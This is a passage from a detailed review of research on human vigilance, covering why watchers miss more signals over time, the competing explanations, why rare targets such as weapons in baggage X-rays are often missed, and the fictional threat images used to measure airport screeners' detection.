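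If watching uses up a general resource, as one camp argues, people should have less and less left for daydreaming. If boredom is the problem, as the other camp argues, they should daydream more often. People report more thoughts unrelated to the task as a watch goes on, which is hard to explain with a simple depletion theory. But this does not show that daydreaming causes the misses, because people might start daydreaming after they have begun to give up on the task.

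Experiments that make the task more interesting give better evidence. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people did better when the task was more engaging or the signals varied in appearance. Varied signals ought to be harder to recognise, so if depletion were the only cause, performance should have declined more steeply.

In these tests, changing a task's difficulty can easily change how interesting it is. An air traffic display with twice as many aircraft is more demanding and probably less boring. Researchers also disagree about what underload theories predict when only the demands increase. Guidetti and colleagues list the prediction as a decrement that stays the same or grows, while Hemmerich and colleagues' review counts poor performance on undemanding tasks as support for underload. A cleaner test is to make a task more interesting without making it easier.

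Underload theories have more trouble explaining the effort that people report. One reply is that returning from a mindless state to an attentive one takes effort, so a bored watcher who keeps bringing her attention back might well end up exhausted. But this doesn't explain why raising the demands of an already demanding task can worsen the decrement.

### Losing control of attention

In 2015 Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed resource-control theory, which combines parts of both approaches. On their account, total attention stays constant throughout the watch. People's minds drift towards their own thoughts by default, and these thoughts use attention that the task needs. Executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and resist distractions, holds attention on the task. As this control weakens, daydreams take up more attention and leave less for the task.

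Suppose a watcher has 100 units of attention and the task needs 70. At first she gives it 90 and uses the other ten to plan dinner. If her control weakens until the task gets only 75, she misses no more signals than before, but she starts to miss more once it gets less than 70. On a harder task that needed 85 units, her performance would decline sooner. The theory can therefore explain steeper declines in harder tasks without assuming that attention runs out.

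Unlike the older theories, it also predicts that executive control should decline along with detection. Two early tests found no support for this. The first measured control repeatedly during a task and found no change, although people usually improve at that task with practice. The second tired people's executive control before a watch, and their detection then declined no differently from anyone else's.

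In a larger test, Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022, *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*) reanalysed data from 617 people, keeping 589 in the analysis. About half had done the task in a laboratory and half online. The task lasted 33 minutes without a break, with a new event about every four seconds.

On most events, people saw a row of five arrows and pressed a key for the direction of the middle one. Half the time the surrounding arrows pointed the other way, which slows people down and causes errors. The size of this interference measures executive control, since someone with good control can ignore the surrounding arrows. On a fifth of events, the middle arrow was noticeably above or below its usual position, and people had to press a different key. On another fifth, a red countdown appeared instead of the arrows, and people had to press any key as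 fast as possible to stop it.

Luna and his collaborators distinguish two kinds of vigilance. The displaced arrows measure executive vigilance, the ability to monitor for a particular signal, decide whether it is present and choose the right response, as a radar operator must. The countdown measures arousal vigilance, the ability to keep reacting quickly to something that always calls for the same response. When executive vigilance declines, people mainly miss more signals, whereas when arousal vigilance declines, they mainly react more slowly and less consistently.

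Over the session, interference grew, hits on the displaced arrows fell and reactions to the countdown slowed. So control declined along with detection, as the theory requires. But people whose control declined more were only slightly more likely to have a larger drop in hits. The correlation was −0.14, so differences in how much control declined accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in how much hits fell.

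Luna and colleagues then compared the third of participants whose control had worsened most with the third whose control had not worsened, about 196 people in each group. Hits fell significantly in both groups, but more steeply in the group whose control had worsened. They found the same difference in separate data from 340 people. Results for reactions to the countdown were inconsistent between the two data sets.

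These results suggest that a loss of control is only part of the explanation, but the weak correlation is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems. Luna and colleagues' measure of how each person's control changed was unreliable, and unreliable measures make correlations smaller. If the reliabilities of the two changes were, hypothetically, 0.2 and 0.5, an observed correlation of −0.14 would correspond to a true one of about −0.44. Some people in the group that seemed to keep its control had probably lost some too, but happened to do well in the later blocks.

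The test has other limits. The displaced arrows made up 20 percent of events, compared with less than 1 percent on Mackworth's clock, so they were hardly rare. The experimenters did not ask participants what they were thinking about, so they could not test the role of mind-wandering. They also did not manipulate control, so something else, such as falling motivation, could have reduced both control and detection.

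### Whether watching is still worth it

The opportunity-cost model may explain why control weakens. It also assumes a fixed capacity, but treats the decline as a change in how people use that capacity. A watcher weighs, perhaps without realizing it, the benefit of continuing against the value of whatever else she could be doing or thinking about. After half an hour with few signals, those alternatives seem more worthwhile than they did at the start.

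If so, raising the value of watching should restore detection even late in a session. Luna and colleagues cite two experiments in which it did. Reteig and others offered people an unexpected sum of money after 60 minutes on a task, and the decrement partly went away. Esterman and others reduced the decrement by making people expect to lose a large sum of money if they made an error.

Partial recovery is hard to interpret. The reward may have been too small to make the watchers try their hardest again, or part of the decline may have come from a depleted resource that money could not replace. Hemmerich and colleagues add in their review that a reward may improve performance only for a short burst. Such a burst could mean that the watcher had only a small reserve left, or that the watcher soon got used to the incentive.

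Curley and colleagues draw a related idea from Hockey's theory of compensatory control, which holds that people have an effort monitor. When their performance drops below the standard they have set themselves, they either put in more effort or accept a lower standard to avoid the strain. If a telephone call made Mackworth's watchers raise their standard again, this would explain why it could revive them. The theory does not easily explain why a warning to be on high alert had no effect on them.

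Opportunity costs are harder to recognise when people have two real tasks. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) reports two experiments in which 123 people in total watched for targets while steering in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. The researchers reasoned that overload should harm performance mainly when targets came quickly, and underload when they came slowly. If people were moving effort to whichever task seemed more worthwhile, performance should improve on one task and worsen on the other, or people should become more or less willing to respond.

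The declines differed between measures and between fast and slow presentation, and Rann and Almor concluded that each of the three explanations accounted for some of the decline. Their design makes it hard to tell how much each one accounted for. In the first experiment, everyone did the target task alone before doing both tasks together, so practice and fatigue from the first session could have affected the second. Many patterns would also count as a shift in effort, so finding one is weak evidence for the opportunity-cost model.

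A more general weakness of the model is that any decline will look like a loss of value if researchers judge how much people value a task by how well they perform it. They need to measure or set the value separately, as the reward experiments did. They also can't simply assume that people stop caring, because the wartime radar operators missed submarines despite having strong reasons to find them.

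Hancock emphasizes motivation most. He argues that the decrement is iatrogenic, or caused by the procedure itself, because an experimenter imposes a watch that nobody would choose to keep. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in people riding in automated cars and doing military surveillance. Their examples show that the decrement also occurs outside laboratories, but they don't fully answer Hancock, since an employer can impose a watch too.

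### Expecting too many signals

Probability matching explains only the stricter criterion, but does so in unusual detail. In 1955 Deese suggested that watchers continually average what they have seen so far to estimate what will come next. Building on this, Craig later found that experienced, well-informed observers tend to report about as many signals as there really are. According to *The vigilance decrement*, he proposed that watchers report too many signals at first because they expect too many, then report fewer as they learn the true rate.

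This would lower the hit rate of the radar operator from the earlier examples. At the start, she reports 84 percent of signals and 2.3 percent of non-signals. In a block with ten signals and 290 non-signals, that gives about 8.4 hits and 6.6 false alarms, or 15 reports in total. To cut her reports to ten at the same sensitivity, she would have to raise her criterion c from 0.5 to about 0.87. She would then make 2.6 false alarms, but her hit rate would fall to 74 percent.

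Her detection rate would have fallen by ten percentage points without her becoming tired, bored or less able to see. Almost three-quarters of her reports would now be correct, up from 56 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed submarine is compared with a false alarm.

Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for such a shift. Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment with the six disks also fits, because the criterion became stricter by more when signals were rarer. People who start with the same expectation would have to correct it more if 2 percent of events were signals than if 36 percent were.

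If people miss more signals over time because they start out expecting too many and then lower their expectations, the decrement should largely disappear when they begin the watch with an accurate idea of how often signals will come. Practice with frequent signals should make it worse. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups practice sessions with different signal rates, then the same watch.

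But probability matching cannot be the whole explanation, because learning the signal rate does not explain why watchers would lapse more often. It also does not fit every decline in hits. In Haubert and colleagues' radar task, the average d′ and c imply about 1.4 reports per signal in the first ten minutes and 1.5 in the last, which shows no sign of watchers converging on one report per signal. These figures are rough, because rates calculated from averages can differ from the average rates.

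### Testing the explanations with remedies

The table sets out what each explanation implies in its simplest form. Its supporters can often add an assumption to accommodate a different result.

| Explanation | What changes during the watch | A more interesting task | A reward late in the watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | The supply of resources shrinks | No benefit, or a steeper decline | Little benefit unless some reserve is left |
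| Underload | The watcher disengages from a dull task | A smaller decline | Some benefit if it renews interest |
| Resource control | Control over attention weakens | A smaller decline if control is easier to keep | Some benefit if it strengthens control |
| Opportunity cost | Other activities seem more worthwhile | A smaller decline | A clear benefit |
| Probability matching | The watcher learns how rare signals are | No direct effect | More reports of every kind if it pays for hits |

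Rest is the most dependable remedy, but one of the least helpful for working out why attention falls. Depletion theorists can say that a break restores mental resources, and underload theorists that it relieves boredom. Mackworth's finding that a break restored detection is difficult to explain by probability matching unless people forget or revise their expectations during the break, because a watcher who has learnt that signals are rare should still know it half an hour later.

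In Jenkins's 1958 experiment, some people had a 30-second interruption every five minutes. *The vigilance decrement* reports that this markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. If a resource does run out, the success of such short breaks implies that it recovers quickly or that the watcher uses little of it in five minutes.

A break might also work by reminding people what they are supposed to be doing. Klein and Feltmate list failure of goal maintenance among the recent theories and attribute it to Ariga and Lleras (2011). If the goal of finding signals fades with continuous use, briefly switching to another task and back should renew it, even if the other task isn't restful. Depletion theories, by contrast, predict that a demanding interruption would help little or do harm.

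Jenkins's result fits either idea. McCormack found that a longer interruption sped up responses more than a shorter one. Both interruptions would have made people return to the goal once, so this is some evidence that time off matters as well. A better comparison would give one group a rest and another an equally long but demanding task.

Making the task harder has produced contradictory results. Luna and others once gave three groups the same displays of arrows and countdowns but different instructions. One group had to respond only to the displaced arrows, another also had to stop the countdowns, and a third had to do both and report the direction of the ordinary arrows. Hits declined much less in the group with two tasks than in the groups with one or three. A moderate load seemed to keep people engaged without overloading them.

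This result did not hold up when Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024), in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, repeated the one-task and two-task versions with 120 new people, 60 on each. They had predicted that the two-task group would not decline, but both groups did. When they added data from 120 people who had done all three tasks in earlier studies, the decline was largest with three tasks, as overload theories predict.

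The failed replication is a good reason not to recommend extra work as a remedy. It is weaker evidence about the theories, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the new experiment or the older ones. The new participants had also spent about 28 minutes in a brain scanner before the task, which may have affected how they watched.

The same experiment tested brain stimulation. Half the participants received a weak electric current through the scalp for about 28 minutes, over a region at the back right of the brain that helps keep goals active and respond to new events. The other half wore the same equipment but received only brief changes in current at the start and end. Stimulation did not reduce the decline in either of the easier versions, although in the earlier data it had reduced the decline for people with three tasks.

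One possible explanation is that the current supports a mental function that is strained only in the hardest version. Another is that performance declined more in that version, which left more room for improvement. In the new experiment, 62 percent of the people who received no real stimulation thought they were getting it, compared with 42 percent of the people who did receive it. This difference could have been chance, but if believing in the treatment makes people try harder, the difference would have hidden some of any real benefit.

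Brain stimulation and caffeine seem to affect different kinds of vigilance. In the same research programme, stimulation reduced the decline in executive vigilance but not in arousal vigilance. Luna and colleagues cite other work in which caffeine affected arousal vigilance. This pattern is hard to explain if a single resource supports both abilities. It also suggests that coffee might keep someone reacting quickly but help her less in deciding whether a faint blip is a submarine.

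### Spiders, rats and dolphins

Some other animals also miss more signals over time, which may limit how much of the explanation can be specific to humans. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 2019 study in which Melrose and others compared people with jumping spiders over three periods of about four minutes each. People's detection rate fell from about 80 to 70 percent, and the spiders' from about 57 to 40 percent. Two-year-old rats also show a decrement.

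Spiders presumably don't think about unrelated plans or resent tedious work, so neither can be necessary for every decline of this kind. But people and spiders may decline for different reasons, since any nervous system that responds less to repeated events could produce a similar curve.

Caffeine reduced the decrement in spiders, and caffeine, nicotine and amphetamine each reversed it in rats. This makes it less likely that the animals had simply learnt how rare the signals were, since a stimulant should not make them forget that. Stimulants improved the animals' detection of signals as well as their reaction speed, unlike in Luna and colleagues' account of people. Arousal may have mattered more in the animal tasks than it does when people watch for displaced arrows.

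Dolphins seem to be an exception. In 2009 Ridgway and others reported that dolphins could keep detecting target tones for at least 120 hours without a break, so the decrement is not an unavoidable result of watching for a long time. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that dolphins can sleep with one half of the brain at a time. If each half rests in turn, neither has kept watch for 120 hours, which makes the finding weak evidence against depletion.

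### Which explanations can be true together

The clearest conflict between the theories is over whether the total supply of attention shrinks, as in depletion theories, or stays constant, as in resource control and opportunity cost theories. The argument has lasted so long because nobody has found a way to measure the supply separately from performance.

Hemmerich and colleagues review a theory that would reconcile depletion with opportunity cost. It holds that the brain's ordinary fuel does run short, but that the brain also has glycogen in reserve and uses it only when the task seems worth it. A late reward would then produce a real but temporary recovery. This fits experiments in which rewards had brief effects, although those experiments did not measure glycogen.

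Underload, resource control and opportunity cost are easier to combine because they may describe different stages of the same process. A dull task makes other thoughts more attractive, the watcher puts less effort into resisting them, and her attention drifts. Probability matching is compatible with all three because it concerns how readily people report what they notice, and a watcher can learn that signals are rare while also growing bored.

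Depletion and underload could each explain the decrement in different tasks. Some researchers put them on one scale, with active fatigue from too much demand at one end and passive fatigue from too little at the other. Performance should then be best somewhere in the middle. The two-task experiment seemed to support this idea, but its replication did not.

Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will cover every case, and that several will often operate at once. They are probably right, but this is useful only if researchers can predict which explanation will dominate in a given task. Otherwise they can attribute a steep decline to overload if the task was hard and to underload if it was easy, and no result could show that the combined theory is wrong.

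### Why wakefulness pedals can miss an inattentive driver

Railways have long tried to detect failing vigilance with devices that require the driver to confirm they are awake by doing something simple, such as working a pedal or acknowledging a periodic prompt. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, explain that drivers can learn the movement so well that they carry it out automatically, even when they are paying little attention to the line ahead.

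The distinction between executive and arousal vigilance helps to explain this. Watching for a stop signal requires a driver to look outside, recognise the signal and choose to brake. Pressing the pedal takes the same movement every time, whatever is on the track. After thousands of repetitions, pressing it may take even less attention than stopping a countdown, because the regular rhythm lets the driver prepare the movement in advance.

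Suppose a train driver must press a device once every 30 seconds. A driver who presses on time but thinks about something else for 20 seconds between presses will have a perfect record. At 40 metres per second, the train travels 800 metres in those 20 seconds. The device is useful for catching a driver who has collapsed or fallen deeply asleep, but it would not detect this lapse.

Bosch and colleagues looked for better measures of fatigue in 14 professional train drivers in a simulator and six on a real railway. They drove, spent an hour on a tiring memory task that used sounds, and then drove again. Heart rate variability and breathing rate changed as expected in both settings. Brain activity, blinking and the behavioural measures showed no clear pattern, although the researchers had expected tired drivers to miss more activations of the dead man's handle.

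With so few drivers, the study could easily have missed a modest change. The memory task also tired the drivers by giving them a lot to do, whereas a driver supervising an automated train on a quiet line is more likely to have too little to do. A measure that detects fatigue from the memory task may not detect the kind that comes from having too little to do.

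## Misses caused by rarity rather than time

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, however long they have been watching. A watcher can miss many signals in the first minute, before she gets tired or bored, because signals are rare and she expects to find nothing.

Suppose signals make up half of the events one operator sees and 1 percent of the events another sees. The first operator misses 7 percent of signals at the start of the watch and 17 percent at the end, while the second misses 30 percent at the start and 40 percent at the end. Both have a vigilance decrement of ten percentage points. The low-prevalence effect is the 23-point difference between them, which is present from the start.

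Most evidence on the effect comes from visual search, where people look through a crowded picture and say whether it contains a target. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, signals in the older vigilance experiments appeared only briefly, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the searcher decides to move on. A searcher can therefore miss a target by stopping too soon, which was not possible in Mackworth's clock test.

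### Rare tools and rare weapons

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 people look for tools among overlapping, partly transparent pictures of objects, like the contents of an X-rayed bag. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16 percent when one in 10 did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. They also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare.

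Two years later, Wolfe and others repeated the comparison with realistic luggage X-rays, using guns and knives as the targets. People missed 20 percent of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and 46 percent when only 2 percent of the bags did. Other researchers have since found the effect with letters, driving hazards, moving displays, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

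Training does not remove the effect of rarity. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested officers who had just learnt to screen bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers examined five sets of X-rays, and banned items were rare in every set except the fourth. They detected more of them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when banned items were rare again. If time on task had been the main influence, the fifth set should have been the worst. But the officers had also had more practice by the later sets, which could account for some of the gain.

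People can be far worse at detecting particular kinds of target that hardly ever appear. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players also had much less practice at recognising the rarest items, so the items differed in more than rarity.

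### A stricter criterion, a shorter search or a hasty answer

Suppose a bag holds 12 objects, one of them a weapon, and a screener recognises 90 percent of the weapons she looks at. If she stops after nine objects, she has a 75 percent chance of looking at the weapon, so she finds it about 68 percent of the time. She would miss it just as often if she looked at all 12 objects but demanded so much evidence that she reported only 68 percent of weapons. Searching for longer would help only in the first case.

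Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before calling an object a target and also stop looking sooner. In their model, the searcher judges one object after another. Rarity raises her decision criterion, which determines how much evidence she needs, and lowers a separate quitting threshold, which determines when she stops looking and answers "no".

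Researchers first tested the simpler idea that people give the more frequent answer too quickly. When 98 percent of simulated bags contained a target, people made more false alarms, as this idea predicts. But their frequent "yes" answers were no faster, and their rare "no" answers became much slower, which a general tendency to rush the usual answer would not produce.

Eye movements provide more direct evidence of shorter searches. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer.

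Some misses seem to happen after the searcher has seen the target. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), had 20 young adults look for tools among up to 18 objects. Half the participants could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer. Nobody received feedback, so they had to notice their own mistakes.

| Prevalence | Misses without a correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
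|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At 2 percent prevalence, people who had a key for correcting their answers used it to fix well over half of their misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed "no", and that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. The second conclusion is less well supported, because the final miss rate still rose from 4 to 10 percent as prevalence fell. The group had only ten people, so the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence that prevalence had no effect.

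Their results also show that hasty answers can look like a stricter criterion. In the group without the key, the false-alarm rate was 0.70 percent at 50 percent prevalence, 0.22 percent at 10 percent, and 0.06 percent at 2 percent. The usual formulas give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 at all three levels, while the criterion (c) rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. The other group's corrections suggest that many of the misses were slips, even though these values look like a pure change in how much evidence people demanded. The exact values are uncertain because people averaged fewer than one false alarm per block.

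According to Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, later researchers did not find that slips explain the effect in general. Quitting early does not fully explain it either. In the 2007 baggage study, Wolfe and others slowed people down by penalising fast answers, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff objected that these people might have delayed the start of their search or been distracted by timing themselves.

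*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) extends the argument to moving displays, where it attributes the effect to the activation threshold, roughly how strongly an object must register before the searcher responds to it. This is plausible for a radar operator, who watches one continuous display and has no separate pictures to abandon early.

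Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute these misses mainly to mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets at 10 or 50 percent prevalence. If they are right, rarity and time on task both cause misses partly by making attention drift. But mind wandering alone can't easily explain the extra false alarms at 98 percent prevalence, and even a perfectly attentive watcher would have a reason to miss more signals when they are rare.

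### The best criterion when signals are rare

An ideal observer knows the prevalence p of signals and tries to minimize the total loss from her mistakes. A miss has a loss of C_M, a false alarm has a loss of C_FA, and correct decisions have none. She gets an impression of strength x, which signals produce with likelihood f_S(x) and non-signals with likelihood f_N(x).

If she reports a signal, she pays for a false alarm whenever the event was a non-signal, so her expected cost is proportional to (1 − p) × f_N(x) × C_FA. If she stays silent, it is proportional to p × f_S(x) × C_M. She should report when silence would cost more:

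f_S(x) / f_N(x) > [(1 − p) / p] × (C_FA / C_M)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the impression is when the event is a signal than when it is not. The right side is the threshold that ratio must exceed for her to report a signal. If 1 percent of events are signals and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the threshold is 99, so she should report a signal only if the impression is more than 99 times as likely when the event is a signal.

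Suppose the impressions form two normal curves of equal width, d′ standard deviations apart. If x is the distance from the midpoint between them, the signal curve has its average at d′/2 and the non-signal curve at −d′/2. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

½[(x + d′/2)² − (x − d′/2)²] = d′x

She should therefore report when d′x exceeds the logarithm of the required ratio, which puts the best criterion at

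c* = ln{[(1 − p) / p] × (C_FA / C_M)} / d′

Her miss rate is the share of the signal curve below c*. The table gives the results for a d′ of 3.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best criterion c* | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | Equal | 0.73 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | Equal | 1.53 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99 times as high | 0 | 7% | 7% |

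When signals appear in 1 percent of cases and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the ideal observer misses about half the signals, although she sees as well as before and never stops looking. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this exactly offsets the rarity of signals, and her miss rate returns to 7 percent.

The formula doesn't depend on time, so if she knows the prevalence before she starts, she should use this criterion from the first event. Measuring the miss rate that early would take many watchers, because at 60 events a minute and 1 percent prevalence, fewer than half would be shown a signal in the first minute.

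### Rarity and time in the same watch

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, varied how common signals were and also tracked performance over time. In their experiment with rows of six disks, five groups watched for 40 minutes, with signals making up 2, 6, 18, 24 or 36 percent of the rows. At one row every two seconds, each person viewed about 1,200 rows, which included about 24 signals in the 2 percent group and about 432 in the 36 percent group.

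Groups with more frequent signals had more hits and more false alarms. The analysis suggested that prevalence had changed their criterion rather than their sensitivity. Rarity explains this difference between groups, while time explains the fall in hits and false alarms within each group over the watch.

The criterion in the experiment appears to have become more liberal as signals became more frequent, although *The vigilance decrement* describes it as shifting "from liberal to conservative as signal probability increased". The review's own graph generally shows lower values of c in the groups with more frequent signals, and a lower criterion fits the rise in both hits and false alarms.

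Rarity and time both affected the criterion here, so a researcher cannot tell from a high value of c which was responsible. Separating them requires comparing people at different prevalence levels and following each person over time. Even then, if the criterion rose during the watch because people were learning how rare signals were, as probability matching implies, some of the apparent decrement is a low-prevalence effect that took time to develop.

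The effects of rarity and time are easier to tell apart when prevalence changes during a session. In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert made prevalence rise and fall smoothly over 1,000 displays. People's criterion and the speed of their "no" answers changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity did not. When targets became common again, people became more willing to report them, even though they had been searching for longer.

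A more recent experiment, *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, found effects of both time and signal rarity in 56 people. Non-signal pictures appeared for 0.8 seconds and signals for 1.2 seconds. Detection and d′ fell over time and the criterion became stricter, while people responded more often when signals made up a larger share of the pictures. Baddeley and Colquhoun had found no fall in d′, possibly because their participants could compare the six disks directly, whereas people in the newer experiment had to compare each duration with a remembered standard.

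### When rarity makes people report more

Rarity can also make people less strict about what counts as a signal. In 2018 Levari and others showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and gradually made blue dots less common. People began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change.

Lyu and colleagues, including Levari and Wolfe, found that feedback could determine which way people's judgments shifted when targets became rare. In their first experiment, they analysed the answers of 51 people who judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each condition, half of the first 200 dots were blue, and then the share fell to a tenth without warning. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they had feedback and more lenient when they didn't, but their sensitivity hardly changed.

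The researchers suggest that people notice different things in the two conditions. Without feedback, someone may notice that she is answering "blue" less often, suspect that she has become too strict, and relax her criterion. With feedback, she learns that more of her mistakes are now false alarms, so she becomes stricter.

Feedback can't be essential for the low-prevalence effect, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and people still missed tools more often when they were rare. But they announced the prevalence before each set of displays. Perhaps the effect depends mostly on people knowing that signals have become rare, and feedback is one way to find out. Airport screeners get little feedback about the weapons they miss, but they know that very few bags contain one.

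Lyu and colleagues' experiment also shows that people can be strict from the start of a task. Those who had just judged rare blue dots with feedback then judged dots without feedback, half of which were blue at first. They started this second condition less willing to call a dot blue than they had been at the start of the first. When the researchers repeated the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had the feedback condition first again carried their strictness into the second, but this time they did not become more lenient when targets became rare.

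### Whether missing rare signals is a mistake

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an observer using the best criterion can still miss about half of the rare signals. In 10,000 events with 1 percent prevalence and a d′ of 3, she would make about 51 misses and 12 false alarms, or 63 mistakes. Moving to a criterion of zero would reduce her misses to about seven but raise her false alarms to about 661. She would find about 45 more signals, with an average of about 15 extra false alarms for each.

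That would be worthwhile at an airport if a false alarm meant opening a harmless bag and a miss meant letting a bomb onto a plane. The screener might then be responding rationally to the wrong consequences, because false alarms immediately bring delays and annoyed passengers, while she usually never hears about a miss.

Fleck and Mitroff's results suggest that weighing misses and false alarms wrongly is only part of the explanation. With a d′ of 3.7 and both errors weighted equally, an ideal observer would have missed 3, 10 and 20 percent of the tools as they became rarer. People without the correction key missed 10, 19 and 31 percent, although the researchers had told them it was imperative not to miss any. Their misses rose about as much as the ideal observer's, but they missed too many even when half the displays contained a tool. Slips probably account for much of the excess. They are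 plainly errors by the searcher's own standard, since people with the correction key reversed so many of them.

Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, suggest that people try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. This amounts to probability matching, because a watcher whose misses equal her false alarms makes as many reports as there are signals. At 50 percent prevalence, this strategy gives the ideal criterion if the two errors are equally bad. At 1 percent prevalence and a d′ of 3, it gives about 37 of each error per 10,000 events, so she misses about 37 of the 100 signals. Fleck and Mitroff's participants made roughly ten misses for every false alarm, but they had no feedback to help them balance the two.

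Changing the rewards helps, but it does not seem to offset rarity completely. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones. When reward and prevalence favoured different targets, however, prevalence had the stronger influence.

Stopping a search early can also be rational when weapons are rare, because most of the extra time would go to bags without one. Searching every bag for one more second adds two seconds per weapon present if half of all bags contain a weapon, but 100 seconds if only one bag in 100 does. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how many more weapons it would reveal and how long passengers can wait.

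Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and others tried in 2007, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. Only one increased detection of rare targets. This change inserted short bursts of displays with frequent targets and feedback among the ordinary displays. It also increased false alarms, as one should expect from any remedy that only relaxes the criterion. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if a miss is serious enough.

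*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested a more scattered version, inserting displays with known targets and feedback throughout the search, much as airports insert fictional threats into real X-rays. People looking for a T among Ls missed fewer rare targets. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind appeared in the inserted displays, so practice with one kind of rare target may do little for another.

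## Evidence from baggage screeners and mammogram readers

Most of the experiments described so far used volunteers who lost nothing when they missed a double jump or a displaced arrow. Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, sees the decrement as people's adaptation to monitoring that others force on them, and blames the designers of the work rather than the operators.

His objection could mean that the decrement occurs only in the laboratory, in which case trained staff doing real work should not show it. Or it could mean that enforced monitoring produces a decrement anywhere. In that case, trained staff's performance should decline when other people control how fast and how long they watch, and decline less when they control this themselves.

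Baggage screeners and mammogram readers allow a closer test than Hemmerich and colleagues' examples, because computers record their decisions during ordinary work. Screeners' pace depends heavily on how fast passengers arrive, while mammogram readers largely set their own.

### The 20-minute limit and the one-hour experiments

European Union regulation 2015/1998 allows airport screeners to review X-ray images continuously for at most 20 minutes. They must then take a 10-minute break or move to another task, such as searching bags by hand. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that this limit did not come from research on X-ray screening. An airport security expert told them that people believe the limit came from vigilance experiments, where performance often fell after about 15 minutes.

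Baggage screening differs from those experiments in three ways that could matter. The screener has time to search a still image, and she looks for many kinds of object at once. She also says "yes" fairly often, because passengers pack water bottles and other forbidden items far more often than bombs.

In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners inspect simulated cabin baggage for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked without breaks. When one image in eight contained a target, false alarms fell between the first and second 20 minutes, and screeners decided faster and faster over the hour. The hit rate stayed about the same.

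Breaks did not improve performance, as the same researchers had already reported in a conference paper, *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (2019). But people who worked without breaks reported more distress.

In 2007 Ghylin and others tested professional screeners over four one-hour blocks and found that hits, false alarms and response times fell after the first hour, which suggests that the screeners began to require stronger evidence before reporting a threat. In 2019 Chavaillaz and others gave novices three break schedules during an hour of simulated screening and found no difference in performance between the schedules.

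These results don't show that a screener can work safely for an hour at an airport, because real threats are much rarer than one bag in eight and the participants knew they were in an experiment. Researchers therefore needed a way to measure detection during real shifts.

### Measuring detection with fictional threats

An airport can't measure a screener's hit rate with real bombs, because she may never see one. Threat image projection solves this by inserting a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system notifies her that it was fictional, and she inspects the bag again without it. If she misses it, the system notifies her and records a miss.

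The basic idea predates airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed ways to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient.

Fictional threats usually appear in 1 to 4 percent of bags. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise people for their scores. For these uses, scores must reflect real differences between screeners. That is hard to ensure when the computer places a random threat at a random position in a random bag, because one screener may get easier images than another.

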